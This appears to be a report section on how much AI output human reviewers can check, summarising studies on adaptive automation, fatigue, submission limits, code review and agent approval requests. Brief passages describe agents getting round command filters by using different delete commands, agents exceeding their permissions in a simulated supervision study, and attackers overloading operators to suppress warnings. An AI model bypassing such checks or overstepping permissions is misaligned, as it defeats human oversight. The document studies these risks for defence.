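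Most research on adjusting a person's load while they work comes from aviation, where the practice is usually called *adaptive automation*. Software takes over some of the person's tasks when the load gets too high and returns them when it drops.

### One turn of the loop

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for an assistant that would help air traffic controllers with routine jobs, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code. Controllers would still make every decision about separating aircraft.

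The software first collects signs of load: how complex the traffic is, how many routine jobs are waiting and, if the sensors are reliable enough, the controller's mental state. It rates each sign as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future, and combines the two ratings:

score = *a* × current rating + *b* × predicted rating, where *a* + *b* = 1.

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, a current load of 2 and a predicted load of 3 give a score of 2.5. The highest of the three scores determines whether the controller needs help.

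Suppose help starts when the score reaches 2.5 and stops when it falls to 1.5. If the predicted load drops to 2, the score falls to 2.0 and the help continues. With a single limit of 2.25, help would start and stop every time the forecast moved between medium and high. Engineers call the use of two limits *hysteresis*. The score must also stay past a limit for a minimum time before help starts or stops, so the software doesn't react to a brief spike.

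The assistant helps at one of two levels. At the lower level, it proposes to take a job and the controller approves or refuses. At the higher level, it takes the job, notifies the controller and gives them a short time to veto it. The higher level is unavailable when the estimate of the controller's mental state is missing or doubtful. Veyrié and colleagues specify this design and discuss it with controllers, but don't test whether it improves performance.

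A closed loop for reviewers would need a signal that changes quickly enough to be useful. If the time a reviewer spends varies from item to item by about half its average, the software needs roughly 16 items to distinguish a 25% fall in that average from chance. A reviewer would finish 16 product descriptions, at about half a minute each, in less than ten minutes, but 16 reports that normally take 12 minutes each would take well over two hours even at the hurried pace. A closed loop based on reading time could therefore work for short, similar items, but for long documents it would often react too late to prevent harm.

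### What a review queue can change

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classify adaptive systems by what they change and what triggers the change. An adaptive system can change at least five things about a review queue, and each change has a drawback.

| What changes | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Send the next ten drafts to a colleague | The colleague may be just as busy |
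| Order | Put payment code ahead of page layouts | Low-priority items may wait indefinitely |
| Depth of check | Check the riskiest step of an agent's work instead of all of it | The error may be in another step |
| Mix of work | Put a difficult case into a run of routine ones | The reviewer loses time switching subjects |
| Breaks | Offer a pause between items | The queue grows in the meantime |

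Changing the order is an old idea. In Avionics' *Q&A* (2005), the US Navy officer Dylan Schmorrow described a system for soldiers that held back low- and medium-priority messages while the wearer was concentrating but still delivered urgent ones.

The comparison with aviation is weaker when software adjusts the number of items or the depth of each check. An autopilot can fly the aircraft while the pilot talks to the tower, so the task still gets done. When software removes an AI output from a reviewer's queue, the output has to wait, go to someone else or be released unchecked. Another AI system could check it, but that system may have the same blind spots as the one that wrote it.

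### Brain signals as a trigger

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists five kinds of trigger, following Wilson and Russell (2007): critical events, the person's performance, signals from the body, a model of the person's thinking, and combinations of these. For a reviewer, the trigger might be a batch of urgent cases, a missed seeded error, a change in blinking or a count of the cases already done.

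Wilson and Russell also tested using body signals to time help for people controlling simulated drones. Operators performed better when help arrived while their signals indicated high workload than when it arrived at random. Limits set for each operator worked better than one limit for the whole group.

*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) reports the most realistic test with air traffic controllers. Twelve students near the end of their controller training wore caps that recorded brain activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). Each student first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three of heavy traffic to train the software to tell the two apart, which it did correctly about 75% of the time. Each student then did two 15-minute sessions that began with easy traffic and ended with heavy. In one session, the radar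 screen changed whenever the student's 30-second average workload score passed a personal limit. It then showed only critical alerts, hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, and highlighted the aircraft that was calling.

The help came on more often in heavy traffic than in easy traffic, and students carried out commands faster in the session with help. Their NASA-TLX workload ratings were also lower with help, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.068). Each rating covered the whole session, including the easy part where little changed, so the ratings may understate a real benefit.

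The experiment compared help with no help, so it doesn't show that the brain signals were necessary. Hiding irrelevant aircraft whenever traffic passed a fixed level might have worked equally well. A stricter test, which some earlier researchers ran, would give a second group the same help at the times set by the first group's brain signals. Command speed is also a poor measure of errors, and a reviewer who works faster could easily do worse.

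Afergan (2014) proposed that a drone-planning simulator make changes only when its estimate of the operator's state is highly certain, and only to things the operator has no reason to be watching. Review software could follow the second rule by rearranging items the reviewer hasn't opened yet and leaving the current document alone.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with manual work or fixed automation. People rated their workload about half a standard deviation lower with adaptive automation. Task performance improved by 0.35 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60), and measures such as noticing critical events improved by 0.30. These gains are useful, but most of the studies simulated control and monitoring, where automation can take over a task completely. None measured whether people kept their skills in the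 long term.

### When the adjustment adds to the load

Triggers based on the person's performance gave the smallest and least consistent benefits in Johnson's analysis. In some experiments, people rated their workload, fatigue and anxiety higher with these triggers than with triggers based on events or when they could switch the automation on themselves. Johnson suggests that people may worry about the system taking over when their performance drops.

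Reviewers might react the same way if software cut their queue each time they missed a seeded error. They would probably take the cut as a reprimand, and it would come after they had started missing errors. Missed seeded errors may be more useful for setting limits between shifts than for changing the load during one.

Switching a task between a person and automation also takes effort. In *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, Rowan (2023) ran three experiments, each with 40 people, on a simulator that combines several cockpit tasks. When the automation took over a tracking task or handed it back, pupil size and people's own ratings suggested that their workload could stay raised for up to 30 seconds. Their scores did not change significantly around the switches. In the third experiment, 15 of the 40 people did not immediately notice that the automation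 had taken over, despite several cues on the screen.

These results support a minimum wait between changes. If software changed a person's tasks every two minutes and the person needed 30 seconds to adjust to each change, they would spend a quarter of their time adjusting. Reviewers may need longer to adjust than Rowan's participants did if a change interrupts them partway through an item, so software should make changes between items.

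*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) examined how the switch to automation should happen. In this US Army study, 24 aviators watched warning lights, tuned radios, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced fuel tanks at the same time. The team considered live body signals too unreliable to control the automation, so a computer model estimated the load from the combination of tasks under way. When the estimate passed a limit, the automation either took over a task without asking or suggested doing so and let the aviator decide.

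Pilots understood the situation better when they could choose whether the automation took over. They scored 0.82 to 0.85 out of 1 on questions about what was happening, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 when they had no choice. But one of the questions was which tasks had recently been automated, and that is easier to answer for someone who made the decision. Pilots also trusted the automation more when they had the choice.

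Some sessions included a panel that showed the estimated workload and the limits. Vogl and colleagues conclude that this panel increased workload, and recommend leaving it out by default. Their averages don't clearly support that conclusion. Pilots' pupils widened less with the panel (5–6%) than without it (8–10%), and their multitasking scores were higher with it. The pilots' average NASA-TLX workload ratings were between 60 and 62 out of 100 in every condition.

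The evidence is stronger for asking reviewers before changing their load, and review software could easily do this by offering to send the next ten drafts to a colleague. But reviewers often misjudge how well they are checking, so an exhausted reviewer may turn the offer down. An organisation could let reviewers decline until they reach a firm limit on hours.

### Choosing which cases go to a tired expert

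*Learning to defer* is a method in which software learns which cases an AI system should decide alone and which should go to a person. Earlier versions assumed that the person was equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption. In their method, FALCON, a person's accuracy depends on *n*, the number of cases they have already handled in the session. Accuracy rises during a warm-up and peaks when *n* reaches *n*₁:

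accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (*n* ÷ *n*₁)²

After that it falls towards a minimum:

accuracy = minimum + (peak − minimum) ÷ (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *n*₂)))

*n*₂ is the point where the decline is steepest, and *k* sets how sudden it is. For example, an expert's accuracy might start at 85%, peak at 95% after 10 cases and be able to fall as low as 65%. With *n*₂ = 40 and *k* = 0.1, this expert is right 80% of the time after 40 cases and 66% after 70.

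Each case sent to the expert now makes the expert less accurate on later ones, so the software has to plan ahead. A moderately hard case in the morning may be worth leaving to the AI if a harder one is likely to follow. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a *constrained Markov decision process*, a way of making a series of choices when each choice affects the next and the total has a limit. At each step, the software knows the current case and *n*. It chooses the AI or the expert, and *n* goes up by one only if the expert gets the case. Training rewards correct answers and keeps the expert's share of the cases between two limits:

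maximise: correct answers − λ₁ × (share above the upper limit) − λ₂ × (share below the lower limit)

The penalties λ₁ and λ₂ rise during training whenever the expert's share of cases goes outside its limits. With limits of 55% and 65%, the expert ends up with about 60% of the cases.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on photographs, pictures that evoke emotions, and two sets of microscope images. On each, it beat the best of four earlier methods by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points in accuracy, averaged over every possible division of work between AI and expert. The table gives the same measure for the photographs, with experts who tired at different speeds.

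| How quickly the expert tired | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| At a normal rate | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Rapidly | 67.4% | 72.4% |

The experts were simulated by a program that gave the right answer with the probability set by the curve and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. Its accuracy did not depend on how hard a case was, whereas real experts make more mistakes on hard cases, including some that also mislead the AI. Every case tired the simulated expert equally, and it never recovered during a session. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation needs real people and that harder cases probably cause more fatigue.

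The benefit depends on how steep the fatigue curve is. When the simulated expert hardly tired, dividing the work was no more accurate than using the better of the expert or the AI for everything. Zhang and colleagues support their curves with a 1997 study in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, but the much larger English and Norwegian records show far smaller declines over 200 cases. An organisation would need to measure how its own reviewers tire before expecting much gain from the method.

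FALCON also never observes the expert. It counts cases and assumes a pattern of fatigue, so in this report's terms it is open-loop, and it would treat someone who had slept for three hours like someone who had slept for eight. The expert in the experiment decides cases without seeing the AI's answer, so the task is not a review of AI outputs. Where a person must check every output, designers could still use the same calculation to choose which items the reviewer checks in depth while fresh.

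### Hiding alerts from a busy sailor

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a scenario closer to review. A sailor who runs a submarine's combat system also checks AI-generated warnings about a network of nearly a thousand devices, and each warning includes the AI's reasoning. Many of the warnings are about trivial problems, such as outdated printer software, and the sailor learns to ignore the display.

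The proposed system estimates the sailor's load from data that the submarine already records. More than 15 nearby vessels, a torpedo in the water or three manoeuvres in the past hour would each count as high load. For each warning, the system chooses among four responses: let the AI handle it and keep a record, have the sailor check the riskiest step, have the sailor check all the reasoning, or send it to experts ashore if the submarine can communicate. As load rises, the system shows the sailor fewer low-value warnings. When the submarine's external connections are active and an intrusion is more likely, the system lowers its threshold for showing warnings, however busy the sailor is.

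Conklin and colleagues hypothesize that such data predict how well people review, but they have not tested this. They also worry that their system could train operators to rubber-stamp the AI's decisions, because the AI would handle more warnings when people have the least attention to question it. Their answer is to keep every hidden warning for later audit and require operators to review a sample at regular intervals.

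Forced samples should help keep operators in practice, but they find errors slowly. If the AI mishandles 1% of the warnings it deals with alone, a daily sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including a mistake, and a week of samples has about a 75% chance. An audit after the event also can't undo an intrusion. The samples would have to come mostly from quiet periods, or they would add to the load the system is meant to reduce.

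Another weakness is that the system relies partly on the AI's own confidence to judge which warnings are risky, so it is likely to hide a warning that the AI confidently misjudges. Attackers might also try to keep the crew busy so that the crew sees fewer warnings. Conklin and colleagues partly anticipate this by leaving out signals that an attacker could influence, such as how fast the display changes. An office queue has a similar problem if staff can get a weak report approved by submitting it when reviewers are busiest.

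### Monitoring the people who review

Conklin and colleagues present it as an advantage that the submarine system needs no sensors on the body and so doesn't require the sailor's consent. But an estimate of how overloaded someone is can affect their career, even if it comes from a ship's instruments. Conklin and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they warn that the system must not disadvantage people whose normal capacity differs from the average.

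In the air traffic experiment, the students volunteered and gave written consent, and the researchers released only group results. A reviewer would find it harder to refuse an employer who asks for brain or heart recordings. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be freely given, and regulators generally doubt that it can be when an employer asks, so an employer would normally need another legal basis. The recordings may also reveal health data, which have extra protection.

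Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble lists anger and satisfaction as examples of emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so software that estimates tiredness from blinking is less likely to be banned than software that detects annoyance. Stress, which sensors in the air traffic project estimate, is in neither list. In Germany, employers with a works council also need its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance.

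The United States has no general federal law against measuring employees' attention, but recording brain activity could count as a medical examination. The Americans with Disabilities Act allows employers to require medical examinations of current staff only when they are job-related and necessary for the business.

An adjustment loop needs much less information than its sensors collect. Veyrié and colleagues' rules use only a rating of the controller's mental state (low, medium or high) and a figure for the rating's reliability. A reviewer's computer could calculate the rating, change the queue and delete the recording. But auditors need to know why the software hid an item, and a log of those reasons would also show when the reviewer was struggling. An organisation could let auditors see the log but keep it from the reviewer's manager.

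A button that lets reviewers slow the queue would need no sensors. But it would rely on reviewers noticing when they are overloaded, which they don't always do, and they would probably stop using it if their manager counted how often they pressed it.

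## When there is more output than reviewers can check

Slowing a reviewer's queue or passing drafts to a colleague helps only while somebody in the organisation has time to check them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this requirement as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

An institution has more output than its reviewers can check when V × L is greater than C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs for a check of the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available in that period for checks of that depth. This is the same arithmetic as one reviewer's utilisation, applied to a whole institution. If 1,000 outputs a month need half an hour each, the load is 500 hours. A team with 400 hours has to leave a fifth of the outputs unchecked or cut the average check from 30 minutes to 24.

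### When load passes capacity

Naito assumes that the load grows by a fixed percentage each year. If today's load is W and the growth rate is g, the load after t years is W × (1 + g)^t. With fixed capacity, the load reaches C after

t = ln(C ÷ W) ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

Suppose a team has 1,000 hours a month for review and a load of 500 hours. If the load grows 30% a year, it passes capacity after 0.693 ÷ 0.262, or 2.6 years. The load also grows about 30% a year if the number of outputs rises 18% and each takes 10% longer to check. The table shows what the team could gain from different changes.

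| Change | Load passes capacity after |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years |
| Add 10% of today's capacity every year | 3.9 years |
| Cut the growth of the load from 30% to 15% | 5.0 years |
| Double capacity now | 5.3 years |
| Cut the time per item by 95% for good | 14.1 years |

At this growth rate, doubling capacity adds 2.6 years, however large the team is. Slowing growth adds more time for a team that starts with more spare capacity. A team with ten times the capacity it needs would keep up for 8.8 years with no change, 11.4 if it doubled its staff and 16.5 if it halved the growth rate.

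Naito doesn't claim that any real institution has these numbers. There are signs that volume is rising quickly in some places. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. But one month's increase isn't enough to establish a growth rate, and nobody has measured whether the time per item is growing.

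Naito also limits the argument to fields where errors can do serious harm, no mechanical test can show whether an output is right, people are accountable for the result, and anyone can submit work. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals fit this description. Reviewing a hospital's scans does not, because the number of scans depends on how many patients the hospital treats. With a fixed caseload like that, hiring and better tools may be enough.

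### A simulation with assumed numbers

Naito also ran 100,000 simulations, with random values for the unknown quantities, to estimate how long different strategies would keep the load within capacity. The hypothetical institution began with a load of 10% to 50% of capacity. Volume then grew by 10% to 27% a year and the time per item by 10% to 40%.

When the institution relied on hiring and training alone, the load exceeded capacity after a median of five years. Adding a limit on how much each verified person could submit and a charge for unusually long or complex submissions raised the median to eight years. This combination outlasted hiring alone in 91% of the runs.

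These results depend on ranges that Naito chose rather than measured. The advantage disappeared if submitters learned to get around the charge within about six years. On its own, the limit on submissions lasted a median of five years, the same as hiring, partly because Naito assumed that running it would slow hiring. But when the time per item stayed constant, the limit alone kept the load within capacity for all 30 simulated years. So the case for anything more complicated than a limit depends on the time per item growing, which is the quantity with the least evidence.

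### Code review at one company

Software companies have the best records of review under pressure. Programmers usually propose a change to a program as a *pull request*, which colleagues review before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer.

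When the company reached the goal after ten months, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers commented on 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end, and they approved about half of pull requests without comment throughout.

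Shares alone may not show how the amount of review changed. The table converts them to counts for every 100 pull requests at the start, assuming that the shares and the growth in volume cover the same period.

| | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | about 150 |
| No human review | 11 | about 100 |

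The number of pull requests that received reviewer comments grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. Each person therefore kept doing about the same amount of close review, and most of the extra code was approved without comment or got no human review at all. This would make sense if people have a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, although a reviewer can also read a change closely without commenting.

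The company's code did not visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may have different results.

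GitHub, the main site for hosting code, reported that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that in a sample of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests to popular projects, 61% had no recorded review and only 16% had any recorded human involvement. The people who run these projects may have read some of the other 84% without leaving a record.

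In public AI research projects, human comments per 1,000 lines of code have fallen by about half since early 2024, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). AI-written pull requests in these projects were a median of 8 percentage points less likely than others to get a human review. But this difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific accounts caused the gap.

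### A backlog in open source

Prolific accounts were also a problem for Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine that accepts code from anyone. Lamb (2026), who helps run the project, writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that it had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb used to feel that every contributor deserved a proper review, because writing a pull request took real effort. Now, prompting an AI agent to write a pull request can take much less effort than reviewing it.

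The project now limits outside contributors to three open pull requests, and its AI policy asks agents not to submit work without meaningful human oversight. Maintainers are quicker to close pull requests from contributors who ignore comments or reply with unedited AI text. Contributors now run the automatic tests on their own accounts, because the project's tests had sometimes waited more than seven hours to start.

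Lamb also sends more work back, even after someone else has approved it. After one such request, an author cut more than 1,200 lines of changes to 191 that showed clearly what the code now did. These requests give authors some of the work of making a change easy to check. Lamb doesn't give figures for errors caught. The number of open pull requests is still climbing, so the new rules have not brought the load down to what reviewers can handle.

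### Limiting submissions

DataFusion's limit makes contributors decide which of their pull requests matter most, but it doesn't limit how many people contribute. The number of first-time contributors per month more than tripled between June and October, and 1,000 newcomers could still submit 3,000 pull requests at three each. Ladybird, a web browser, goes further and accepts code only from its maintainers. The scientific preprint server arXiv now limits each person to two submissions a month.

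People limited to fewer submissions may put more into each one. After the European Patent Office began charging extra in 2008 for applications with many claims (the numbered statements of what a patent protects), applicants filed fewer claims but kept about the same breadth of protection. Naito's proposed charge therefore combines several features that staff can count without judging the content. In the simplest version, an application with twice the usual number of pages, claims and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and one that is normal on all three scores 1. The charge for a high score would be time, such as a 16-hour wait at an office that checks the applicant's identity. Naito offers the wait only to show that such a charge is possible, and hopes someone will find a less burdensome one.

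The law may also prevent limits on how much people can submit for review. In 2007, the US patent office issued a rule limiting applicants to 25 claims unless they met extra conditions, but it withdrew the rule in 2009 after a court challenge.

### Capping reviewers' hours

An institution can also protect reviewers directly by limiting the hours they spend on review and carrying unfinished work over to the next week. Naito suggests setting the limit from records of how error rates rise with workload, and using seeded errors to check that the limit still works.

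A cap on weekly review hours prevents overload, but it doesn't guarantee that reviewers will ever finish. If 130 hours of work arrive each week and the cap is 100, the backlog grows by 30 hours a week. After ten weeks, a new submission waits three weeks for its review. The institution then has to explain the delay, whereas without a cap it could easily overlook a decline in the quality of review. Nobody has tested whether reviewers with such a cap catch more errors. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) similarly recommends fixed time windows for reviewing AI output, but mostly on the basis of practical experience.

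### Checking the riskiest outputs

If reviewers can't check everything, they can choose what to check. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs contain errors and there is time to check 200. A random choice will include about four of the errors. If an organisation can rank the outputs by risk well enough to put 14 of the errors among the top 200, reviewers will see more than three times as many in the same time.

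Ranking outputs by risk is the hard part. Many AI agents that work on a person's own computer classify commands as safe or risky by their wording. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and this kind of filter contributed to 52 of them. An agent blocked from using the usual delete command can delete a file with a different one, and a command that looks harmless can run a script that contains harmful code.

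Ranking by risk is the only approach that promises both few interruptions and strong security, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), but none of the widely used agents it covers had adopted it. An organisation would need regular sample checks, like those proposed for the submarine's hidden warnings, to find out what the ranking misses. The ranking could also account for reviewers' fatigue, as in the fatigue-based method for dividing work between an AI system and an expert.

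### Approval requests from AI agents

Some AI agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, so a user can have hundreds of small reviews to do in one session. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they respond to these requests, allowing more than one answer. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

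Developers who review code carefully may be less careful with an agent's requests to act. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote for them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. That figure would include a developer who did this only for low-risk actions, such as reading project files. Still, code review won't catch every mistake, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any sign of it in the finished code.

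Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests, according to a figure that Salerno and colleagues cite. That doesn't prove that they aren't reading the requests, because a careful person would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment that gives better evidence, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. A person had explicitly approved most of these overreaching actions. Some participants could also set rules in advance, but their rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or having an AI model review it. They set most of the rules to "ask", so they still had to answer the requests.

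Fewer approval requests would leave reviewers more time for each. Anthropic reports that running commands in a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer, cuts the number of requests by 84%. If a session brings 200 requests and each takes 20 seconds to check properly, checking them all takes 67 minutes. After an 84% cut, it takes 11 minutes.

Reviewers can also approve the agent's plan once instead of approving each step. The main weakness is that they may accept a bad plan because its steps look sensible, as people did with wrong answers when they saw flowcharts of agents' work.

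Zhong and colleagues built a system that lets an agent work while holding back its changes to files, then shows the user the actual changes. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the decision was left to the user, but the test didn't measure whether users would spot the damage. The system still asks before an agent opens sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone.

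### AI as the first reader

The strongest evidence that AI can take over part of a reviewer's reading comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026). The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the other, software scored the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the cases and two read those with the highest scores.

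Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload, from two readings per woman to about 1.1, so roughly one woman in eight got a second reader. In Naito's model, 30% annual growth would cancel a 44% cut in the load after 2.2 years, but a screening programme with a stable number of women would keep the benefit.

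The trial's findings apply only partly to the review of AI outputs. A radiologist still looked at every woman's images, so AI mostly replaced the second reader. Shared blind spots were also less of a concern because the AI was examining images of patients, not another AI system's work. In software development, the same product may both write and review code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, list Copilot and Codex among the agents that appear as both authors and reviewers.

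The evidence on AI code reviewers is less encouraging. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that developers merged 45% of the pull requests reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by people. But the reviewers weren't assigned at random, and people may have left the least interesting pull requests to AI. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations and found that developers adopted suggestions from people more often than those from AI. The AI suggestions they adopted also added more complexity to the code than the human ones did. AI reviewers have probably improved since these data were collected, and neither study counted the errors that AI reviewers caught.

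Automatic tests can also screen output before human review. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), however, four maintainers judged 296 AI-written pull requests and would have rejected many that had passed the tests. Their judgments were an imperfect standard, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged.

When an AI reviews output first, people may stop checking it themselves, however good or bad the AI's review is. Lamb reports that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests apparently because a coding agent has already approved them, and thinks this has made the code worse.

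### Whether human review will become nominal

Naito argues that growth in volume can cancel the gains from better AI, as in the earlier comparison of an older and a better system. This answers people who expect review to cope because, as AI improves, reviewers will have fewer errors to correct and those they miss will do less harm overall. The outcome depends on whether volume grows faster than the error rate falls. If an agency receives three times as many applications, halving the error rate still leaves it with 1.5 times as many wrong approvals, while cutting the error rate to a tenth reduces them by 70%.

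Naito also argues that more accurate outputs reduce only part of a reviewer's work. Someone still has to work out whether a passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion, and then act on the outputs they accept, for example by changing a patient's treatment. The remaining errors are also easier to miss because they are rare.

Others expect AI to check AI, which would let review grow as fast as output. Naito replies that if a person is responsible for the result, someone has to verify the checker, and that takes reviewers' time. But people can verify a checker from a sample, which weakens this objection. If reviewers carefully recheck 300 randomly chosen outputs that the AI checker passed and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its passes are wrong. That holds whether the checker passed 10,000 outputs or a million.

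But sampling controls only the average error rate. A rate just under 1% could still mean almost 10,000 errors in a million outputs, which may be fine for product descriptions but not for prescriptions. Sampling also works only if reviewers can recognise the errors in the sample.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also worry that reviewers lose skills they no longer use, and think that long use of AI wears down reviewers' attention too. If they are right, reviewers could become worse at the job even when their load is within capacity. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their expertise. They draw on research about automation and early studies of AI, and do not test whether these measures keep reviewers accurate.

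The case for limiting submissions is strongest where anyone can submit work with almost no effort or expense. But limits can turn away an inventor with a complicated invention or a newcomer who might have become a maintainer, and wealthy applicants can pay other people to wait for them. Naito accepts this, but argues that an overloaded institution rations its attention anyway, by making people wait or by judging work on the author's reputation. People can at least challenge a rule that is stated openly.

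Limits don't solve the problem permanently either. In year 20 of Naito's simulation, more than 90% of demand exceeded capacity in the median run under every strategy. If load grew that fast for that long, even an institution with strict limits would have to turn away most submissions or release some outputs without individual human review.

A company has an easier option than a patent office because it controls how much its own staff and agents produce. The company that He and colleagues studied had a target for merged pull requests, which didn't measure whether anyone had read the code. They recommend that companies also set targets for how much of the code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review.
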